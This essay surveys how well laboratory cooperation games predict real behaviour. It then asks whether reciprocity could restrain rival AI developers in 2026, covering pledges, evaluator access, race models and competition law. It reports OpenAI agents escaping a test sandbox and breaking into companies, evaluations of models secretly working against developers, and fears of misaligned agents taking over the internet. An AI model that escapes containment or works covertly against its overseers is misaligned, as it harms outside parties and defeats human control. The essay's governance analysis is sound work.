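Other studies of resource users and villagers found that play in laboratory experiments did not predict behaviour in naturally occurring settings. Maarten Voors and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2012 from work in rural Sierra Leone.

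### Why people might behave differently in a laboratory

The best-known doubts come from a 2007 critique by the economists Steven Levitt and John List. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) lists their six concerns. Experimenters watch the participants, whose choices are rarely fully anonymous. Context affects those choices, and experimenters can't control all of it. The stakes and the participants differ from those in real life. The games also restrict what players can do and how long they interact.

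Levitt and List described a person's satisfaction with a choice as the sum of a moral part and a money part. Scrutiny strengthens the moral part, so laboratories should make people look more generous than they are. Higher stakes strengthen the money part. Suppose breaking a promise earns a player 4 euros but feels as bad to her as losing 10, so she keeps it. If the stakes are a hundred times higher and her discomfort stays the same, she breaks it to gain 400 euros. If her discomfort grows with the harm she causes, she may still keep it. The effect of stakes therefore depends on how much her discomfort grows with the harm, which the model leaves open.

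List had found such a case among sports-card dealers. In laboratory-style sessions, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered generous prices. In their own market, where buyers could not easily check a card's quality, out-of-town dealers did this much less than local dealers, who had a reputation to protect. Some of the dealers' apparent kindness came from concern about being seen or remembered.

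The six concerns don't all imply that cooperation is harder outside the laboratory, though. A company that breaks a public commitment may face more scrutiny than a student who breaks a promise in an experiment, and it usually expects to interact with its rivals for more than ten rounds. Guala's doubts about whether individuals punish free riders outside the laboratory apply to only one mechanism and don't rule out the others.

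### Testing the link directly

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez brought 363 people to a London laboratory on three days of one week. On the first day, participants reported how often they had helped others in the past. On the second, they played seven short games, including a four-player public goods game in which each player had £10 and contributions to a shared fund were doubled. On the third, they did an unrelated task, received their pay in cash and met an actor on the way out. Depending on the session, the actor asked for help carrying boxes, asked to borrow a phone, or collected money for one of two charities or for the laboratory.

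The researchers compared eight decisions from the games with behaviour in the five situations and with a combined measure of donations. Of these 48 correlations, one was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. Contributions in the public goods game did not significantly predict any of the field behaviour. They correlated weakly with self-reported helpfulness, and no correlation between a game and the questionnaire exceeded 0.2.

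The test was unlikely to detect weak relationships because only 44 to 73 people faced each situation. In the boxes situation, 88 percent helped, which left few refusals to predict. None of the situations involved a resource that the participants shared.

The 2019 version of *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* adds a meta-analysis of earlier studies. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that 39.7 percent of the correlations between games and field behaviour in that meta-analysis were significant, and that the average correlation was 0.14. With a correlation of 0.14, about 54 or 55 in 100 people who give more than the median in a game would also rank above the median outside it, compared with 50 by chance. The true average may be lower, since journals prefer positive results. If every true correlation in the London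 study had been 0.14, a rough calculation suggests that about eight of the 48 should have been significant.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez then made a game more like the behaviour they wanted to predict. They used the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has to accept the division. A few days after playing, students met a woman collecting for charity on their university's square, and some weeks later they received an email about volunteering. Each version of the game added one feature of the encounter on the square, and about 100 people played each version. (The first two versions had the same players.)

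| Version of the game | Correlation with donations on the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Share €5 with another student | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Share €5 with a charity | about 0.18 | 0.14 |
| The same, with money the player has earned | about 0.58 | −0.04 |
| The same, with a collector asking in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

At a correlation of 0.65, about 72 in 100 above-median givers would also give more than the median on the square. Most of the improvement came from having people earn the money first. But the more closely the game matched the donation, the more weakly it correlated with volunteering. Donating and volunteering had a correlation of only 0.02 among 366 people. People who cooperate in one setting often do not in another, which partly explains why a game may correlate weakly with one particular act. This inconsistency also helps explain the results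 from Brazil and Ethiopia, where the game posed the same kind of problem as the players' daily work.

### When a group decides

Companies and governments usually decide through groups, which tend to compete more than individuals do. *Beyond the Group Mind*, by Tim Wildschut and colleagues, found this across 130 comparisons and attributed it to greed and fear. Members of a group can justify exploiting the other side as loyalty to their own, and they expect the other group to exploit them.

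Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, reviewed economic experiments and reached a compatible view. Groups reason more steps ahead than individuals and come closer to what theory predicts for selfish players. This helps them in problems with a right answer but harms them in social dilemmas played once, where selfish choices leave everyone worse off. In a 2007 trust experiment by Tamar Kugler and colleagues, for instance, groups sent less money to their partners than individuals did, though they returned about as much.

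The same foresight can favour cooperation when players meet repeatedly. In 2016 John Kagel and Peter McGee compared pairs who decided jointly with individuals in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The pairs cooperated less than the individuals at first, but with experience they soon cooperated more. Their recorded discussions show that they worked out how much they could earn by cooperating until near the end and expected their opponents to see it too. So deciding in groups tends to lower cooperation in a single encounter but can raise it among experienced players who meet repeatedly, for as long as they calculate that cooperating benefits them.

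### Deciding on someone else's behalf

A manager who decides for shareholders can see a selfish choice as a duty. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber (2010) let some players either divide money with a recipient themselves or hire an agent to do it. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. The players who hired agents did not have to make the selfish choice themselves, and the agents could say they were doing what their employers wanted.

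Delegation had the opposite effect when the delegate acted for the whole group. In a 2011 experiment by Hamman, Weber and Jonathan Woon, groups playing a public goods game elected one member to decide how much all of them would give. They tended to elect cooperative people, who then had everyone contribute, which removed the free-rider problem. The two results differ because the hired agent served one side, as a chief executive does, while the elected member resembled a regulator or an industry body with power over all its members.

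### Executives and diplomats

The evidence does not support a simple rule about how professionals differ from students, who have little experience of bargaining for large sums. Many critics assume that professionals would be more selfish. In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, Brad LeVeck and colleagues (2014) recruited 102 people from policy and business, with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy, to play the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. These professionals were more likely than students and members of the public to reject low offers, and the more experienced among them demanded more.

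A person who rejects a low offer gives up money to avoid an unequal deal, much as a contributor pays to fine a free rider. Experienced negotiators may therefore be more willing to penalise a partner who takes advantage of them, but they may also find it harder to reach an agreement, particularly when the two sides disagree about what is fair. The study can't show which effect is larger, because the ultimatum game has no common fund or resource.

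In 2004 Ernst Fehr and John List had chief executives play the game with investors and trustees. The executives trusted more than students and returned more, so together they earned substantially more. Some investors could threaten to fine a trustee who returned too little. Among both executives and students, investors who made the threat got less back, and those who could have made it but chose not to got the most back. The executives used the threat less often than the students.

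### When others may be asking an AI

People now also make decisions with advice from language models, which may change how others treat them. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, tested this in April 2026 with 241 people from the University of Bonn's participant pool, who played the standard four-player public goods game once. In two of the three conditions, participants were not allowed to consult AI. Some of them learned that this rule applied to the whole group, and others that some group members might be using AI.

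Participants whose group members might use AI gave 7.4 tokens on average, against 9.5 when nobody could. This is a fall of 22 percent, or about 0.3 standard deviations. (The paper reports 29 percent because it divides by the lower contribution.) The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain, since a rough interval from the published averages runs from just below zero to more than 4 tokens. Effort in a weakest-link game also fell, from 12.6 hours out of 20 to 10.4. The researchers had predicted an increase because they thought AI would help people see that everyone does best when all choose the maximum.

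Participants who faced possible AI users felt less close to their group and thought others considered a lower contribution appropriate, 6.6 tokens instead of 8.6. However, their forecasts of what others would actually give fell by only half a token, which was not a significant change. A player who matched her forecast exactly would have cut her contribution by half a token, about a quarter of the drop in contributions. Changed ideas about what group members owed one another may explain more of the drop. Resentment may too, since these participants had to follow a rule that others did not. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of unequal access from that of AI itself.

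The share of conditional cooperators hardly changed (73 percent without AI and 80 percent with it), though they responded somewhat less strongly to what others gave. People still returned cooperation but started from a lower level. The game lasted one round, so players could not learn whether the AI users among them were any less generous.

Atella-Suri and Kube describe an experiment by Jobu Babin and Chauhan in which advice from AI raised contributions to a public good, though human advice worked better. They also asked two chatbots for advice on their own game, 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing in 95 cases. Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing in 43 cases and the full 20 tokens in 54. A group that followed Gemini's advice would give about 11 tokens on average, more than the participants gave on their own, and a group that followed ChatGPT's would give at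 most 1. The effect of AI advice therefore depends on which model people consult, and their partners usually can't know that.

### AI as a player

People tend to cooperate less with an AI than with a human. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tried to close this gap in a prisoner's dilemma with 1,152 participants. Players exchanged two rounds of messages before each choice and knew whether their partner was a machine. The researchers instructed the language models to be selfish, cooperative or fair, where "fair" meant balancing both sides' interests with a slight preference for the model's own.

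People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other humans. They cooperated significantly less with the selfish agents (a gap of 0.97 standard deviations) and with the cooperative ones (0.52), which always kept their promises. Some participants apparently saw an unconditional cooperator as someone to exploit, as groups do in Wildschut's meta-analysis. Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke a promise. But the fair agents also differed from the others in other ways, so this does not show that occasionally breaking a promise increases cooperation.

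Language models have also played commons games with one another. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had groups of models share a simulated resource, such as a lake whose fish regrow each month unless the stock collapses. Most of the models destroyed the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Talk was critical to the successes, as it was among the Indiana players. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models play a public goods game, adapted from the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, in which they could choose an institution with sanctions. Some ordinary models cooperated steadily, while models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often did badly. These models are now old, and newer ones may play differently.

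Such results show how particular models respond to particular instructions, which matters if people use the models as advisers or let them act on their behalf. They are not evidence about how companies behave, including the companies that build the models. A model in these games neither gains nor loses money. Its training data may include the same games, so it may repeat a textbook answer. Asking one model the same question 100 times measures the variation in its answers, not the variation among 100 people with different histories. A company's choice also depends on its owners, employees, contracts and rivals, none of which are part of the game.

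### What carries over best

Effect sizes are the least reliable findings of these experiments. The same punishment rule raised contributions sharply in Boston but not at all in Athens, and one review's estimate of the average effect of communication was more than twice another's.

Rankings of mechanisms hold up better. Talk did more than fines to promote cooperation in both the Indiana game and the token-harvesting game, and its effect outlasted that of a weakly enforced outside rule in Colombian villages. But among fishers on Colombia's Pacific coast, a small fine did more than talk.

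Changing who plays seems mostly to change how much people cooperate, not the direction of their responses to threats or to others' contributions. Executives trusted more than students, but threats backfired with both groups. In Bonn, the possibility of AI advice lowered contributions, yet most people still gave more when others did. Ethiopian forest users and Swiss citizens also cooperate conditionally, though at very different rates.

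Changing the game can reverse these results. For example, talk within groups can make a contest between the groups more wasteful, and talk among firms can help them fix prices. Anyone who applies the results to a new setting should therefore first check that it has the same structure as the game, especially who gains from cooperation and who loses from it.

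## Whether reciprocity and trust could hold back rival AI developers

Players in commons games often hold back when they expect others to, even when nobody can force them. The companies that build the most capable AI models might do the same, because their leaders know one another, deal with one another repeatedly and would all suffer from a serious accident. This argument depends on seven premises. Experimenters could guarantee most of them because they set the payoffs, chose the group and decided what each player could see and say.

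| Premise | In most laboratory games | Among AI developers, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint is a commons dilemma | The experimenter sets the payoffs and explains them | Nobody knows the size of the danger or of the prize |
| Those who decide return cooperation | About half of players do | Rivals have matched promises, but not yet costly delays |
| Players can see what others do | Exact contributions after every round | Outside evaluators with partial access, chosen by each company |
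| Players may talk | Freely, if the experimenter allows it | In public, or within the limits of competition law |
| Players can punish defectors | Fines at a fixed price | No fines, only publicity, recruitment and appeals to government |
| The game goes on | A known or random number of rounds | Some developers expect AI to speed up its own development soon |
| Nobody can enter | A fixed group | Several American companies and all Chinese ones have signed nothing |

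### What a developer gains by holding back

Employees of the leading AI developers described the dilemma in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026 that asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signers wanted the option to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now.

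Whether restraint is a commons dilemma depends on who would pay for an accident. Suppose there are six developers and extra care costs one of them $60 million. If the lower risk is worth more than $60 million to that company, it will take the extra care on its own. If the lower risk is worth between $10 million and $60 million to each of the six, they face a dilemma like the public goods game. If it is worth less than $10 million to each, the six would skip the extra care even if they acted as one company, although the public might gain a great deal from it.

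The last case is a real possibility. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of that loss would fall on people who do not own an AI company. Reciprocity between developers can only protect the interests they share, so even perfect cooperation among them might produce less care than the public would want.

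Some safety measures can also help a developer compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He reports that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice once a few recruits had done so, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, rivals copy some safety measures to win staff and customers, so those measures are not a sacrifice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that candidates who want the job may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

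According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019), AI companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other to do so, gain a lot when all cooperate and lose a lot when none do. It also helps if a company that cooperates alone loses little and one that defects alone gains little. All but the first of these conditions concern payoffs, which trust cannot change. But when the payoffs are close to balanced, trust can decide the outcome, and race models let us work out how much trust is needed.

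### Near and distant prizes

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race between developers who need a certain number of steps to reach a dominant AI system. Safe developers take one step per round and pay a small cost. Unsafe ones move 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their winnings. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move, as a conditional cooperator would. Over time, developers tend to switch to whatever earns more.

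When the prize is close, it outweighs all the other payoffs. In the model's example, the prize is 10,000 points after 100 steps, or 100 points per step, while the ordinary benefit is 4 points per round. We can ignore the small amounts when calculating what each developer in a two-developer race expects per round. Suppose a developer who is always unsafe has a 60 percent risk of disaster.

| Own conduct | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
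|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 60 | 30 |

At some levels of risk, two developers do better if both are safe, but each gains by being unsafe whatever the other does. When the risk is below 33 percent, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, because the extra speed is worth the danger to them. Between 33 and 78 percent, everyone would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads in the model. Above 78 percent, safe conduct spreads.

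Trust matters in the upper part of that middle range. At a risk of 70 percent, a developer with a safe rival earns 50 points by being safe and 45 by being unsafe. With an unsafe rival, it earns nothing by being safe and 22.5 by being unsafe. Being safe is therefore the better choice only if the chance that the rival is safe exceeds about 82 percent. At a risk of 75 percent, that chance has to exceed only 60 percent. Below a risk of two-thirds, a developer that cares only about its own winnings does better by being unsafe, however much it trusts its rival.

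Copying the rival does not help when the prize is near. A developer that starts safe against an unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round. If it then copies the rival, it stays half a step behind and the rival wins everything. In simulations with a risk of 75 percent, always-unsafe developers made up 81 percent of the population.

When the prize was a million steps away, it was worth only 0.01 points per step, so losing half a step hardly mattered. Under these conditions, developers that copied their rivals did well, particularly when unsafe conduct was hard to detect. In two worked examples with a distant prize, developers that always acted unsafely made up 13 and 20 percent of the population. Han and colleagues conclude that reciprocity is enough in a long race, but that a short one needs outside rewards or penalties.

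The model is limited by its assumptions that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk and that one company wins the entire prize. Real AI companies sell competing products side by side, so second place is worth something, which weakens the case for rushing. But the model's conclusion about short races also fits the experiment with human racers, who often chose unsafe development after their rival did.

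An older model gives a different reason for pessimism. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman let teams with different abilities choose how much speed to give up for safety. A team cares about winning, but may also get some satisfaction if a rival wins safely. Let Δ be the leading team's advantage and e the enmity between the teams, which is 1 if a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster and 0 if it is as good as one's own. If the leader chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, the second team can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. It prefers to do so when

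s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e. With an advantage of 0.3 and full enmity, it chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level doubles to 0.6. Two teams that know they are tied take no precautions. Armstrong and his co-authors found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's abilities. Their model suggests that companies should let rivals verify their safety practices without revealing how close the race is.

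The distance to the prize in 2026 is uncertain, but Amodei's account suggests a short race. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. One way to lengthen the race is his proposal that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model, one that advances the state of the art, to improve later models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

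In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models would separate the start of full self-improvement from dangerous capabilities. If the waits add up, six of 14 days would add 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The 60 to 90 days he recommends might provide that much time if every developer observed them, but the 14 days his company has adopted would not.

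### Pledges, and what the companies did next

A company may hold back for reasons other than conditional cooperation, such as fear of its own product, a lawsuit or the wish to attract staff. Most of the restraint seen in 2026 has one of these explanations.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must add as its models become more capable. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's main promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Its restraint would therefore depend on rivals being too far behind to benefit, whereas a conditional cooperator's restraint depends on others also holding back.

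OpenAI did stop some work, but in response to its own accidents. On 21 July it disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described a further slowdown in August, also after an unreleased model had escaped. OpenAI paused its most capable models again in September after another incident. These pauses may have been expensive and sincere, but no rival's restraint prompted them, so they are not evidence about reciprocity.

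The best example of matching came on 12 September. Amodei proposed that every developer give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to it regardless of what others did. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed the call to pace development, but expected research to continue and thought companies might withhold new capabilities from the public instead. But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to a model that Meta had delayed on its own over safety concerns.

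On 29 September, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* explains that the accord is voluntary and no court will enforce it. Zuckerberg's praise for it is consistent with his earlier view, since the signers promised audits, not a slower pace. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read its terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

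Both companies that had promised to admit evaluators then did so, to different degrees. In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations for narrower projects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they did not meet Altman's September promise. OpenAI linked them to the White House accord and did not mention that promise.

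The pattern resembles the imperfect matching that gradually reduces contributions in public goods games. But it is one exchange between two companies, and both now give outsiders more access than before. Outside pressure may explain some of that change. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the same month, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control.

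Anthropic's next step is harder to explain by pressure. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic will still lose some time, and it did not require a rival to hold back first.

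Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay of their own. They called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and for proof of adequate safeguards before each new level of capability. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), they also wrote that the September pause had been a real competitive setback and that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Press accounts of the essay mention no new delay to match Anthropic's.

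People who would cooperate as individuals may also behave differently as executives. In the experiments, groups and hired agents often acted more selfishly than individuals deciding for themselves. The employees who signed the July statement do not set their companies' schedules, and Anthropic's managers have also answered to new shareholders since the company listed its shares on 19 November.

### What rivals can see of one another

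OpenAI complains that it does not know its rivals' standards, much like a player in a commons game who cannot see what others contribute. Evaluators could supply the missing information if they were independent and free to publish. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out conditions for this in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They say evaluators should control what they publish, and no developer should own them, do other significant business with them or tie their pay to their findings. Each developer should also admit several evaluator organisations and let them disclose where they disagree.

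The agreements of October and November meet some of these conditions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public, and it withholds customer data, legally privileged material and its models' architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need its approval to publish.

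At OpenAI, a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months testing whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Another evaluator, Goodfire, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its project looks more like contract work.

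Developers would also find it hard to compare their restraint with their rivals'. The White House accord provides for no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and each company picks its own evaluators. If each player in a public goods game hired a different person to report her contribution, and each reporter used a different unit, players would learn whether somebody had cheated badly but not whether they were giving as much as the others. Even rare errors can also do damage, because when most players cooperate, most accusations may be false.

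In November OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved over time, and asked other developers to do the same, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI regards it as a rough stand-in for a model's intelligence. A common measure would make limits on capability easier to agree on and check. But it would also let every company see how far ahead or behind it was, and in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, that knowledge makes a close race more dangerous. The figures are therefore more useful with an agreed limit than without one.

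### What the law lets rivals say

Talk was among the most reliable aids to cooperation in the laboratory, but competition law restricts what rival companies may agree to in private. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output almost automatically, and judge most others by their effects. A joint decision to delay new models could look like an agreement to limit output.

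Safety is not a reliable defence under US antitrust law. American engineers once had a professional rule against competing on price, which they defended by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers who agreed on a pause would have to show that it rested on something other than a judgement that competition itself is unsafe.

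Regulators also have reason to be suspicious, because companies can collude to provide less safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the scheme. European law exempts some agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm, if customers receive a fair share of the benefits and the restriction is indispensable. A pause might qualify, but the companies would have to make that case themselves.

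The law also allows a company to delay its own model and announce the delay. Rivals may then do the same, since similar conduct without an agreement does not generally violate American antitrust law. This lets companies reciprocate by example, as players do in games without communication. Publicly inviting rivals to cooperate carries more risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of coupons, after its chief executive described on a call with investors how he would end a price war if his competitor cooperated.

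Companies may also lobby the government together, and legislators can impose rules on all developers that the companies could not negotiate among themselves without legal risk. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support. The signers of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but those meetings are not necessarily immune from competition law.

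*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways to organise a joint pause when a model shows dangerous capabilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with one another to pause, submit to a common auditor, or be legally required to pause. An agreement between developers most resembles the promises that worked in the laboratory, but is probably the most exposed to competition law. A legal requirement avoids that problem but relies on an outside authority instead of trust.

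The same restraint may hurt outsiders. In the price-fixing experiment, talking helped the firms at their customers' expense, and if AI developers slowed down, people who want better medical or coding tools would have to wait longer for them. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the models are, which competition officials are poorly placed to judge.

### What one developer can do to another

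An AI company can criticise a careless competitor, hire its staff, or support stricter laws, but it cannot pay a fee to reduce a rival's earnings by a fixed amount. Recruits who tell other companies why they chose Anthropic impose a small penalty on those companies at no cost to Anthropic. This penalty works only if the employees whom companies compete for care about safety.

Developers could also act together to punish a company that broke a safety agreement, for instance by refusing to license technology to it. But a joint refusal to deal can violate competition law, as can the agreement it would enforce.

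The remaining way to punish a rival that rushes is to abandon one's own restraint and rush too. As in a public goods game, this hurts cooperators as well as the defector, and here it would raise the risk for everybody. The threat is also weak in a short race, where a defector may expect to win before anyone can respond.

Stronger penalties come from outside the group of developers. California's lawsuit could cost OpenAI money whatever its rivals do, and Amodei now argues that only legislation can ensure that all developers comply. Laws would also settle who pays to punish violators, which each company has reason to leave to others. Enforcing them would require inspectors with enough resources to find violations, since the Colombian experiments showed that small fines and rare checks could fail.

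### Developers outside the agreement

Six companies signed the White House accord, but the chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended without signing. Chinese developers were not part of it. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* attacked Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development, and that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China and the United States have since agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which lets them exchange warnings but does not limit either side.

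In the Indiana commons, two outsiders could take nearly all the benefit of six players' restraint. The number of competitors also matters in the race models. Han and colleagues found that unsafe conduct spread under a wider range of conditions as the number of teams rose, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one reckless developer. If each of six developers independently had a 20 percent chance of cutting corners, the chance that at least one did so would be 74 percent.

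Outsiders can also catch up by copying. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic wants governments to crack down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers. Amodei also supports restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China. These measures would keep newcomers out, as a fishing association keeps strangers off its waters. They might also increase enmity between the United States and China, which is a source of danger in the Armstrong model.

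How much the insiders can safely slow down depends on the size of their lead. Alberto thinks that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind to benefit from a pause. If so, those two could hold back for months before a third developer overtook them, and a group of two is easier to organise than a group of eight. But nobody can measure the gap precisely, so a company that wants to keep going can always cite the highest estimate of its rivals' progress.

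### Two readings of the same autumn

One reason for hope is how much changed without any law. In September, employee-like access for outsiders was a proposal in an essay. By the end of November, METR had published findings from inside Anthropic, including that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. OpenAI had opened parts of its training to four evaluators and released data that its competitors could use. Anthropic had delayed a model even though no accident had prompted it.

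Cautious players learn whom they can trust through small steps like those, and each step reduces the uncertainty about the next. Companies could have taken these steps out of self-interest, because the longer a company expects to deal with the same rivals, the more it gains from a reputation for keeping its word. A stock listing may strengthen this motive if investors worry about accidents and lawsuits.

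Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is sceptical of Amodei's call for everyone to slow down, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares at the time. A pause that preserves the developers' ranking hurts the leader less than its rivals. Even if Amodei is sincere, Karpf argues, the industry should not be trusted to regulate itself.

The commitments also became weaker as they became more specific. At OpenAI, employee-like access turned into narrower projects, and even at Anthropic, METR cannot see everything an employee might. Waiting periods of 60 to 90 days became 14 days. The race continued, and OpenAI released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, in November. Häggström compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour is not enough and the driver needs to stop.

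The sceptic's reading fits the events so far slightly better, because nearly every act of restraint that involved a sacrifice followed an accident or came with another advantage. But the record covers only a few months, and we would also expect a slow start from players who are just beginning to trust one another. Anthropic's delay is a cleaner test than any earlier event. Amodei has said that it will last beyond January if the safeguards are not ready. If OpenAI or Google then holds back a training run of its own, without an incident or a court case to explain it, that would be the first clear sign that one developer's sacrifice can prompt another's.
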